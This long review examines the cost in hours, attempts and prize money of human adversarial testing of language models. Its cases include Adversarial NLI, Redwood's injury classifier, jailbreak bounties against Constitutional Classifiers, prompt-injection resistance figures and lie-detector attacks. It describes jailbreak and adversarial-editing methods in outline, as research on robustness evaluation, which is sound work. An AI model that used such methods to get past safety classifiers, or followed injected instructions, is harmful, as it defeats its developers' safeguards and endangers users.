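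The target in the first round was BERT, a pretrained language model that Nie and colleagues had trained further on ordinary inference data. For the second round, they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model, and added the first round's examples to its training data. They trained several copies that differed only in their random starting conditions, and the program picked one at random for each turn so testers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third round used copies that had also been trained on the second round's examples.

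| Round | Apparent failures | Valid failures | Share confirmed | Mean tries | Mean seconds per verified example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 47% | 7.4 | 337 |
| All rounds | 18.5% | 9.5% | 51% | 5.7 | 283 |

The first two columns of percentages are shares of all the examples testers wrote, and the third divides the second by the first. Over the whole project, testers produced on average about one valid failure for every ten examples. If every example had the same independent chance of producing a valid failure, a tester who wrote ten would have a 37% chance of finding none.

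Suppose a tester earns 25 cents a minute and writes one example a minute, and validating each apparent failure costs another 25 cents. A valid failure then costs $1.77 in round 1 and $3.61 in round 2. The pay is invented, but the testers did write about one example a minute. Mean time divided by mean tries is 59 seconds per try in round 1, 56 in round 2 and 44 in round 3. So the testers didn't slow down when they faced a better model. They needed more tries because more of their examples failed to fool it.

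The three rounds aren't directly comparable, however, because the first two used passages from Wikipedia, while the third added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles. Easier material may explain both the fall in time per example from 355 to 284 seconds and the slight rise in valid failures. The Wikipedia passages within round 3 are a fairer comparison. On those, the share of valid failures kept falling, from 8.1% to 6.9%, and the mean number of tries kept rising, though the time per example still fell a little. The number of tries jumped between rounds 1 and 2 partly because the limit rose from five to ten.

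The published times probably leave out some of the work, too. Testers wrote 5.5 examples for each valid failure in round 1 (a valid failure rate of 18.3%) and 12.4 in round 2 (8.1%). The mean tries in the table are much lower, at 3.4 and 6.4. They are close to the number of examples per apparent failure, 3.4 and 6.0, which suggests that they don't include the examples validators later rejected. At 56 seconds per try, the 12.4 examples in round 2 take nearly 12 minutes, about twice the published 355 seconds.

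The share of apparent failures that validators confirmed also fell, from 62% to 49%. Unconfirmed failures fell by a quarter, from 11.4% of all examples in round 1 to 8.5% in round 2, while valid failures fell by more than half. As Guo's formula predicts, testers' mistakes made up a larger share of apparent failures as valid ones became rarer.

Unsuccessful attempts were still useful, because Nie and colleagues added the examples that the model got right to the training data. Someone who wants training data would count the cost differently from someone who only wants failures. Paying to check the failures was worthwhile, because validated failures were much more useful than unvalidated ones in training sets of equal size, especially in the later rounds.

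### Testing alone and in groups

Testers in other projects have needed far longer than five minutes per success. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) timed themselves as testers in a shared task on the Dynabench platform. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. They wrote 100 questions about short passages. Each question could be answered by copying words from the passage, and the testers tried to make the model copy the wrong words. One person worked alone on 49 of the questions, two worked together on 37, and all three worked on 14.

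| Testers in the session | Questions | Apparent failures | Person-time per apparent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 21 | 25 min 37 s |
| 2 | 37 | 19 | 46 min 17 s |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 1 h 13 min 44 s |

Person-time counts every participant, so an hour-long session with two people counts as two hours. Pairs fooled the model on 51% of questions, compared with 43% for people working alone, but this gain was far too small to offset the cost of paying a second person. Each success took about 23 to 26 minutes of clock time in all three arrangements, so adding people saved very little time and multiplied the labor cost. Romero Diaz and colleagues suspect that group sessions lost time to debate, because the three testers' predictions about which questions would fool the model agreed only weakly to moderately. They still recommend some teamwork, since pairs found the task less tedious.

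The numbers are small, and the groups' members changed from session to session. Practice may also matter. The person working alone fooled the model with none of their questions in the first session, then with 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three, excluding questions the platform had misjudged.

Those misjudged questions also add to the cost. Dynabench counted the model's answer as correct if it shared enough words with the tester's answer. One tester asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. The platform accepted the model's answer, *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, although according to the passage he was working on a sequel to it. Ten of the 100 questions fooled the model but got no credit. Counting the five from solo sessions would cut the time per success from about 26 minutes to 21. But these are all apparent failures, and the cost would rise again if validators rejected some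 of them.

### Attacking a model that has learned from earlier attacks

In Adversarial NLI, the source texts and rules changed along with the target model. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* comes closer to isolating the model's effect. Its contractors edited story snippets until a classifier no longer detected that someone was being injured. Redwood Research timed them against the original classifier and against a version that had undergone *adversarial training*, meaning that the researchers had added earlier failures to its training data. Contractors attacked both versions with and without editing tools. The tools highlighted the most influential words and, when a contractor clicked on a word, showed replacements ranked by how far each would lower the classifier's score.

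| Minutes per successful attack (95% interval) | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, both with and without the tools. The tools cut that time by 35% against the original classifier and 41% against the retrained one. Contractors still took longer to fool the retrained classifier with the tools than to fool the original by hand. These times can't be converted to dollars because Redwood hired its labellers through a third party and didn't know their hourly pay.

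The snippets contractors used to fool the retrained classifier were also somewhat milder than those that fooled the original. A researcher rated ten of each for how blatant and severe the injury was, without knowing which classifier they had fooled. The most blatant snippet to fool the original had a character losing his only hand, while the most blatant one to fool the retrained classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the same tools, they could still find direct injuries that the retrained classifier missed, partly because they tried different things. So some of the increase in cost came from the limits of what the contractors thought to try.

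Validators labelled 46% of the handwritten training examples as injuries, compared with 84% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the final test. In the formula, raising $q$ from 0.46 to 0.84 cuts the cost of a valid failure by 45% if nothing else changes. One likely reason for the higher rate is that contractors in the final test started from snippets that already described an injury and only had to keep it in.

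The cost of a failure rises as the target improves because $p$ is in the denominator. Each time the chance that an attempt succeeds halves, the testers' part of that cost doubles. Adversarial training lowers $p$ by removing the failures that testers found first and could most easily have found again. The validators' part rises only if $q$ falls, as it did in Adversarial NLI.

Adversarial testing in this project took twenty to forty-four minutes per failure, which was much faster than finding failures by labelling ordinary snippets. The researchers also collected 100,033 snippets without adversarial editing, of which 2,447 described an injury. The original and the fully retrained classifier each missed two of these. At least two people had labelled every snippet, so each failure took about 100,000 judgements to find. If a judgement takes ten seconds, that is nearly 280 hours of work per failure.

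### Queries against minutes

Whether people look efficient depends on the unit of measurement. In the film-review experiment, workers made 10.9 queries per valid failure, compared with 293 for BAE, 515 for TextFooler, 3,558 for GENETIC and 140,956 for SememePSO. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compares the human figure with SememePSO's and concludes that people are "far more efficient" than automated systems.

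A worker spent about 28 minutes on each review, longer than either program would need at 100 queries a second. At that rate, TextFooler's 515 queries would take about five seconds and SememePSO's 140,956 would take about 23 minutes. SememePSO would be slower than the worker only if the classifier handled fewer than about 85 queries a second.

The figure of 10.9 also leaves out the queries needed for the highlighting on the workers' screens, as Mozes and colleagues acknowledge. The highlighting showed each word's saliency, measured as the change in the classifier's confidence when a meaningless token replaced the word, which takes one query per word. A 200-word review would therefore need about 200 queries before the worker made any edits, and including them would bring people close to BAE. The comparison is also unfair because the programs could make thousands of queries, which no worker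 would have had the patience to do. Mozes and colleagues suggest testing the programs with the same limited number of queries that people use.

Which unit matters more depends on the target. If it is a small classifier running on the researcher's own computer, queries cost almost nothing and the tester's wages are the main expense, so a program is usually cheaper. But if each query cost one cent, attacking one film review would cost about $1,400 with SememePSO and 11 cents plus wages with a human worker. People would also do better if the model's owner limited the number of queries or blocked accounts that sent thousands of nearly identical texts.

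### Hours and prize money for current models

For today's chat models, published figures on time and money mostly concern *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model to give harmful help that it is supposed to refuse. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of a list of forbidden questions. Finding one is much harder than finding a single sentence that a model misclassifies, and takes correspondingly more hours.

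Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such tests of a system in which separate classifiers watch a chat model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In the first, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions. Over two months, 183 testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. The second was a week-long public demonstration of an updated version, in which 339 testers spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four testers got through all eight, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged one of their four methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

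The $55,000 in prizes comes to about $15 an hour over 3,700 hours, but 335 of the 339 testers received no prize. Anthropic's 3,700-hour figure also leaves out everyone who failed to pass even one question. Including them raises the total to more than 10,000 hours and lowers the average to below $5.50 an hour. When a developer pays only for success, the testers bear the cost of failed attempts. The developer can therefore pay far less than the labour costs, so prize money is a poor measure of how hard a model is to break.

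Other prizes have been of similar size. In April 2026, according to Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions in a biology safety test. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which is still running, gives accepted testers free access to a model, so the company also pays for their queries.

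*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Anthropic's testers attacked four versions of its safeguards, each time with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A finding counted as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Language models graded the answers.

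| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Attempts per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Cheap screening, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Final version, screening on the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The single finding against the final version took its discoverer 30 hours, but all the testers together had spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The cost formula should use this total, because nobody could have known in advance which tester would succeed. At an assumed $50 an hour, the one finding would cost about $87,000. The four universal jailbreaks against the oldest version took 27 hours each on average, and the only one against the second version took 100 hours. These times also leave out the hours spent by unsuccessful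 testers.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final version as the most robust of the four, but a single success in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence for that. By a standard statistical calculation, it is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 36,000, which would be worse than the oldest version's record. The prizes and questions also changed partway through the series. The bounty programme also doesn't represent what every attacker could do. Nobody in it found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

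OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures resistance in attempts instead of hours. In one test, automated attackers talk to the model over several turns and adapt to its replies. If they get $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the model would pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so even a small $p$ matters when $n$ is large. The card also covers *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, which raises the average number of attempts per success from about 27 to about 480.

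The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses expert hours to measure how hard a model is to jailbreak. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has examined. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to forbidden biology questions from one system, because a publicly known method still worked, and more than seven hours for a system released six months later, because the expert had to invent a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

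This fortyfold increase doesn't mean that more capable models are generally harder to break. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the same model could be much easier to break on other subjects than on biology. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences.

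## How testers' beliefs about the model guide their edits

Redwood's researchers found failures that its contractors had missed with the same tools, partly because the researchers thought of different things to try. A tester's ideas depend on their mental model of the language model, which amounts to a set of predictions about individual inputs. Let $b(x)$ be the tester's probability that the language model answers input $x$ correctly. A tester who wants a failure will usually look for inputs where $b(x)$ is low.

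This suggests an argument about the limits of human testing:

1. A tester can try only a few of the possible edits.
2. The tester's beliefs about the model decide which ones.
3. Those beliefs differ systematically from where the model really fails.
4. So the failures that testers find are a skewed sample of the failures that exist.

### Few tries, many possible edits

If a 200-word film review has ten possible replacements for each word, there are 2,000 ways to change one word and about 250 trillion ways to change five. Even if only one in a million of those five-word edits kept the meaning, about 250 million would remain. The workers in the film-review experiment made about 11 queries for each valid failure.

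Testing one edit can sometimes show how a model will handle thousands of similar ones. A classifier that misreads "I'm mad for this movie!" will probably misread other praise that uses a normally negative word. Without such patterns, nobody would find anything in 11 queries. But the tester still has to choose which kinds of edit to try, and similar edits don't always have the same effect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of uneven reliability, starts from the observation that small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one, in ways that are hard to predict. A tester who tries one idiom and sees the model classify it correctly may wrongly give up on idioms.

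### The words people choose to change

The edit logs from the film-review experiment record what workers tried. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* compares the workers' substitutions with those of four programs, using only edited reviews that kept their sentiment.

| Who edited the reviews | How many times more common the old word was than the new one | Distance in meaning | Old words with sentiment | New words with sentiment |
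|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.8 | 0.47 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| GENETIC | 4.5 | 0.44 | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| BAE | 7.4 | 0.69 | 16.5% | 4.3% |
| SememePSO | 11 | 0.66 | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| TextFooler | 12 | 0.57 | 19.8% | 14.2% |

The first column of numbers shows ratios of word frequency in the classifier's training text, converted from average differences in log frequency. Both people and programs tended to replace common words with rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling", but the tendency was much weaker in people. The distance in meaning compares the vectors for the original word and its replacement, and a smaller number means a closer match. People chose closer substitutes than every program except GENETIC.

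People also replaced sentiment words, such as "like" and "great", slightly more often than the programs did, but the difference was statistically significant only against BAE. The difference was clearer in the words people inserted, which carried sentiment significantly more often than those inserted by three of the four programs. People seem to have swapped one opinion for another, while the programs more often replaced an opinion with a neutral word.

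These choices are consistent with a belief that the classifier relies mostly on emotional words, much as a person would. The order in which workers changed words was almost unrelated to the highlighting on their screens (correlation −0.05). If the classifier was weak on rare words, the workers hardly tested that weakness.

However, the workers could have made the same choices without any beliefs about the classifier. Common, close synonyms are the first to come to mind when someone has to preserve meaning and grammar, and sentiment words are the obvious ones to edit in an exercise about sentiment. The evidence also comes from only 43 workers and one collection of reviews. To separate beliefs from writing habits, an experiment would have to change the goal while keeping the rules the same.

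### Rewriting truths as lies and lies as truths

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. Their target was a lie detector, a language model called ModernBERT that they had trained further on short accounts of personal events. Some writers had described real memories, and others had invented a story from a summary of someone else's memory. The detector classified 78% of the accounts correctly. For the experiment, they selected 262 accounts that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, so that a small change in confidence wouldn't flip the label.

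The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before the study. Each of 330 people received one statement and tried to flip the classifier's label by making a true statement look invented or an invented one look true. They had to keep the meaning, write natural and grammatical English, and stay within 20 words of the original length. Each person could submit up to ten rewrites. After each one, the screen showed the classifier's label and confidence for that rewrite and all the earlier ones, and the task ended when the label flipped. Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta, made 330 attacks with the same instructions and feedback.

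Validation worked differently from the film-review experiment because readers can judge whether a review is negative but detect lies barely better than chance, and rewording a story doesn't change whether the event happened. So 349 raters judged whether each rewrite followed realistically from a summary of the original statement. On a five-point scale, the originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and people's rewrites 3.15. Pfründer and colleagues first excluded 37 people who failed attention checks and 52 of Llama's attacks that contained rewrites shorter than the rules allowed. They then dropped the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, which left 223 human and 278 Llama attack sequences.

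| Goal | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a truth look deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make a lie look truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |

The changes to the text help explain this pattern. According to a psychological theory called reality monitoring, accounts of real events contain more detail about sensations, time and place, while invented ones contain more words about thinking. Pfründer and colleagues scored every statement on an index built from these cues. When people made lies look truthful, the index rose by 0.81 on average, and when they made truths look deceptive, it fell by 2.96. They used fewer words about thinking in the first case and more in the second. Llama's rewrites made the text look more truthful under both goals, raising the index by 2.26 for one and 2.57 for the other, and using fewer words about thinking each time.

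The rules were the same for both goals, so writing habits can't explain why people reversed the direction of their edits. Their beliefs about what lies sound like are a better explanation. One participant described making the tone callous by writing that a neighbour "dropped dead" instead of "passed away". Another removed specifics, such as the food, so that the story would sound less like a particular memory. People who succeeded reported changing details more often than those who failed (30.8% against 12.3%) and general rephrasing less often (29.1% against 45.3%). Editing with a specific idea in mind seems to have worked better than general rewording, although people gave these accounts after they knew the result.

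Some of people's apparent insight might have come from feedback. The analysis appears to use each person's most successful rewrite, which was chosen by the classifier's scores. Even if people had made random changes, the best of ten tries would tend to contain cues the classifier responded to. But Llama's rewrites went through the same selection and show no reversal, so selection alone doesn't explain the difference.

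People's beliefs therefore helped them with truths, where Llama almost always failed. With lies, the same beliefs may have held them back. Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama to paraphrase statements without mentioning deception, and one neutral paraphrase made 35.4% of the lies look truthful to the classifier. When told the goal, Llama succeeded with 53.8% on its first attempt. Smoothly rewriting the whole statement was therefore often enough to fool the classifier, even without a theory of lying. People made smaller changes and flipped only about half of the lies in up to ten attempts. Some may not have suspected that heavy rewriting would work, and others may not have been able to write as fluently as Llama. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

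The study also tested only one classifier, so it is unclear why removing details worked. Liars may really give fewer details, or this classifier may have picked up a quirk in how these particular writers invent stories. A quirk is a serious possibility because the classifier did badly on other kinds of lies. Its accuracy was between 51% and 59% on four other collections, including hotel reviews and court testimony, so much of what it had learned applied only to its own training material. On the other hand, people changed the cues in the directions that theories of deception predict. Pfründer and colleagues suggest attacking several classifiers trained on different data, and having people try to fool human judges. If the same rewrites fooled those too, it would be much more likely that people knew something true about lying.

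### Where people expect models to fail

The lie-detector experiment involved a narrow task that people already had opinions about, but researchers have also directly measured what people expect of general-purpose language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

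For most random pairs of questions, people's estimates didn't change. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change them. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it picked the one that did 81% of the time. So people tend to draw similar conclusions from the same evidence. The trained model also predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate more often than a right one (46% against 32%).

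Vafa and colleagues then used the trained model to estimate what people would expect of eight real language models, and compared those expectations with the models' answers. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $b$ be the predicted belief that it will be right. The score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)\,\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,y + \alpha\,(1-y)\,\right]}$$

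where $\alpha$ sets how much the wrong answers count. At $\alpha = 1$, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight, 0.569. At $\alpha = 99$, it had the lowest, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The eight models' scores differ very little, however. The much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392 at the same setting. For testing, the level of the scores matters more than the differences between them. At $\alpha = 99$, the wrong answers dominate, and the score is close to the average of $1-b$ over the questions that the model got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that, on average, people would have given the model a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering questions it went on to fail. They may have been even more confident about the questions it got right, so their beliefs could contain some information. But a tester who looked only where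 failure seemed likely would have missed many of these failures. In one case, Llama 2 correctly worked out who was playing which position after a series of swaps in a football match, which raised people's confidence, and then failed a nearly identical question.

People are better at judging each other than at judging language models. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, participants did well when Vafa and colleagues asked them the same kind of question about a person. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested a likely reason for the difference, that people assume the problems they find difficult are also difficult for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT, which was running GPT-3.5 at the time. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether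 ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for people, though their confidence fell with difficulty about half as steeply as when they predicted another person's answers.

It is especially unhelpful for a tester to assume that the model finds the same things difficult as people do, because a failure is valid only if other people answer the question correctly. A tester who assumes this will expect the model to answer those questions correctly too. They may write harder and harder questions, which also fool the validators, and never try easy ones.

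Other misconceptions would misdirect testers in different ways. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research in which people expected an AI assistant to follow rigid rules or look things up in a database. A tester who expects this might search for a missing rule and overlook answers that vary with the phrasing. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tendency to decide that a language model either can or can't do something. This tendency would lead a tester to abandon a whole subject after one correct answer.

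Most of the detailed measurements come from models that are now out of date, and the evidence on later ones is mixed. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in decision problems, and their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. But in *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, models were more accurate on the questions that experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The experts were rating the questions and not the models, but a tester who used such ratings to decide where to look for errors would have looked in roughly the right places.

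Familiarity with AI may also help. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that seeing an AI fail on easy tasks instead of hard ones changed what people expected of it, but not how much they relied on it. The effect of difficulty appeared mainly in people who rarely follow news or other content about AI. So there is good evidence that ordinary users' beliefs are systematically wrong, but much less evidence that the same is true of specialists who work with current models.

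### What feedback corrects

Unlike survey participants, testers see the model's response to everything they try, so it is reasonable to expect their wrong beliefs to disappear after enough queries. Some evidence supports this. The solo tester in the study by Romero Diaz and colleagues improved from each session to the next. In the lie-detector experiment, the people who eventually succeeded lowered the classifier's confidence further with each attempt.

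Feedback changes some beliefs about a model much faster than others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Without feedback, they expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the real scores adjusted their estimates within four to six sets. But they still expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, even when its scores showed otherwise. Testers need to know where the model is weak, and feedback about its overall accuracy doesn't show this.

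Dreyfuss and Raux found mistakes that lasted even longer in another experiment. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to an AI or a human, and saw after each choice whether the problem was solved. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and a chatty style, only 55% of participants settled on that policy, and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73% found the best policy. Participants saw results only for the option they picked. Similarly, a tester who believes that a model is good at arithmetic, and so never tests its arithmetic, gets no evidence that the belief is wrong.

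Telling people facts about a model only partly improves their judgments of it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who were told an AI's accuracy rates formed more accurate beliefs but still underestimated the rates, and they used its recommendations in much the same way as people who hadn't been told. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people descriptions of where GPT-3.5 was strong and weak. Eighteen of them became better at predicting its failures on a set of 20 questions. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. Each percentage is based on very few questions, but the drop shows how people can misjudge a particular input even when what they've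 been told about a model's weaknesses is true.

Even a tester who learns quickly may have little reason to explore. Suppose a tester has $n$ tries left and knows a trick that works with probability $p$. A new idea has a chance $q$ of being a better trick, one that works with probability $r$, and is otherwise useless. Assume for simplicity that one try is enough to find out. Repeating the old trick yields $np$ failures on average. Trying the new idea once, and then using whichever trick is better, yields more only if

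$$q\,\big[\,r + (n-1)(r-p)\,\big] > p.$$

If a tester's old trick works half the time, and a new idea has a 5% chance of working 80% of the time, the tester needs at least 32 tries left for the new idea to be worth testing. A new trick that would work no better than the old one is never worth the tester's time. But a researcher who wants to map the model's weaknesses would want a second trick even if it worked half as often, because it reveals a different weakness. Testers have a reason to keep using the old trick when a project pays for each failure, as Adversarial NLI did with its bonuses, but doesn't pay more for a new kind.

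This gives testers a reason to repeat themselves, but it isn't evidence that they do. The lie-detector experiment can't provide that evidence, because each person attacked one statement and stopped at the first success. The film-review logs are only suggestive. Workers' edits shifted the classifier's confidence most in the early rounds and much less after about the sixth. The workers may have run out of ideas, or they may have changed the most vulnerable words first.

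### How the sample becomes skewed

Suppose that half of the possible edits to an input change its wording and half change a number, and that the model fails on 10% of the wording edits and 30% of the number edits. A tester who believes that wording is the weak point spends 90 of 100 tries on it. On average, those 90 tries produce nine failures, and the ten tries with numbers produce three. Wording therefore accounts for three-quarters of the failures the tester finds, but only a quarter of all the model's failures.

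Even a tester with accurate beliefs would find a skewed sample of failures. Ninety tries with numbers and ten with wording would produce 27 number failures and one wording failure, so 96% of the failures would involve numbers. Wrong beliefs also lead the tester to find fewer failures (12 instead of 28) and mislead the tester about which kind is more common.

A project can correct some of this by recording every attempt, not just the successes. The first tester's log would contain nine failures in 90 tries and three in ten, which gives the true rates of 10% and 30%. The estimate for numbers would be rough because it comes from only ten tries, and there would be no estimate for a kind of edit that nobody tried.

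The lie-detector results show how much the choice of tester can matter. Someone who saw only the human attacks would conclude that the classifier was equally easy to fool in both directions, while someone who saw only Llama's would conclude that it hardly ever mistakes a truth for a lie. Llama's failures were just as skewed as the human ones, even though it may not have had beliefs in the ordinary sense. The other two language models that Pfründer and colleagues tried, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, also lowered the classifier's confidence much less on truths than on lies.

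Hiring more testers would help to the extent that their beliefs about the model differ. Testers who expect it to be weak on the same inputs will mostly repeat each other's work, and the survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that people's expectations do overlap. Assigning testers their material, as Adversarial NLI did with passages and labels, can force some variety, although testers still choose their own approach.

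Testers' beliefs about the model are a particular problem when users share them. Vafa and colleagues assume that people use a model for tasks where they expect it to succeed. A tester looking for an easy failure instead picks tasks where success seems unlikely. Errors that nobody expects would then receive the least testing, and they would occur in the tasks where people use the model most.

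## Whether seeing inside the model corrects testers' beliefs

If testers look in the wrong places because they misjudge the model, showing them what it relies on might help. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, suggests that tools for tracing an output back to parts of the input could help human red-teamers find what triggers bad behaviour. The highlighting that the quiz writers used was an early tool of this kind, and its results were mixed.

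### Predicting an answer and changing it

An explanation might help a tester predict the model's answer, or it might help them find an edit that changes it. The second can take much less knowledge. Suppose a linear classifier sorts reviews into genuine and fake by computing

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ measures how prominent word $i$ is in the review, $w_i$ is that word's weight and $b$ is a constant. It answers "fake" if $s$ is positive and "genuine" if $s$ is negative. To predict the answer, a person has to estimate the whole sum, including words that nearly cancel out. To lower the score, they only need to find one word with a positive weight and delete it. Flipping the answer is harder than lowering the score, because the edits together have to push $s$ past zero.

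Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers a single input, for example by highlighting the words that mattered most in one review. A *global* explanation describes what the model does across inputs, for example by listing the words it most strongly associates with fake reviews. Testers need knowledge that still applies when they move on to a new text.

### Editing hotel reviews

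*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested both skills on classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People label about 60% of these reviews correctly, compared with 87.8% for the linear classifier and 89.8% for one built on BERT. The researchers chose the task partly because they expected participants to have few preconceptions about it, but people in the lie-detector experiment had definite ideas about what deception sounds like, which suggests otherwise.

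The 173 participants, about 25 to a group, each worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews. For each review, they guessed the classifier's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence in that prediction. The prediction and confidence updated as they worked. Most groups also saw highlighting, but only on the training reviews, where it appeared after the guess and updated with each edit. Participants averaged 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 texts.

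Participants could change anything that didn't affect the reviewer's experience of the hotel. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but couldn't invent a complaint about the staff. The researchers checked the edits themselves instead of using separate validators. Participants tried to flip the classifier's verdict whether or not it was correct, so a flip didn't always mean the classifier had failed. If the original verdict was wrong, the flip corrected it.

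For the linear classifier, the highlighting showed its own word weights. For BERT, Arora and colleagues tried two popular local methods. LIME makes many small changes to a review, fits a simple linear model to BERT's responses, and uses that model's weights. Integrated gradients extends the saliency calculation from the quiz experiment:

$$\text{IG}_i = (v_i - v_i^0)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(v^0 + \alpha(v - v^0)\big)}{\partial v_i}\,d\alpha.$$

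Here $v$ is the review in numerical form, $v^0$ is a reference point such as a blank text, and $f$ is the log of the probability that BERT assigns to its verdict. Integrated gradients averages the rate of change over the whole path from the reference point to the review, whereas the quiz writers' highlighting used the rate at a single point.

The global explanations came from a "student", a linear model trained to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 other reviews. Its labels matched BERT's 88.2% of the time. One group saw highlighting based on the student's word weights. A second group saw the same highlighting plus a list of the 20 words the student associated most strongly with each label.

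| Classifier and explanation | Verdicts guessed | Flipped in training | Flipped in testing | Confidence drop in training (points) | Confidence drop in testing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
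| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, even for the linear classifier, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret.

With the linear classifier's weights on screen, participants flipped more than four times as many verdicts. After the weights were removed, they flipped barely more than the group that had never seen them, though they lowered the classifier's confidence further. They may have remembered enough influential words to lower the score, but not enough to push it past zero. The evidence for even this small benefit is weak. The 95% interval for the three-point difference runs from −0.2 to 6.0 in Arora and colleagues' regression, although they call the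 difference statistically significant.

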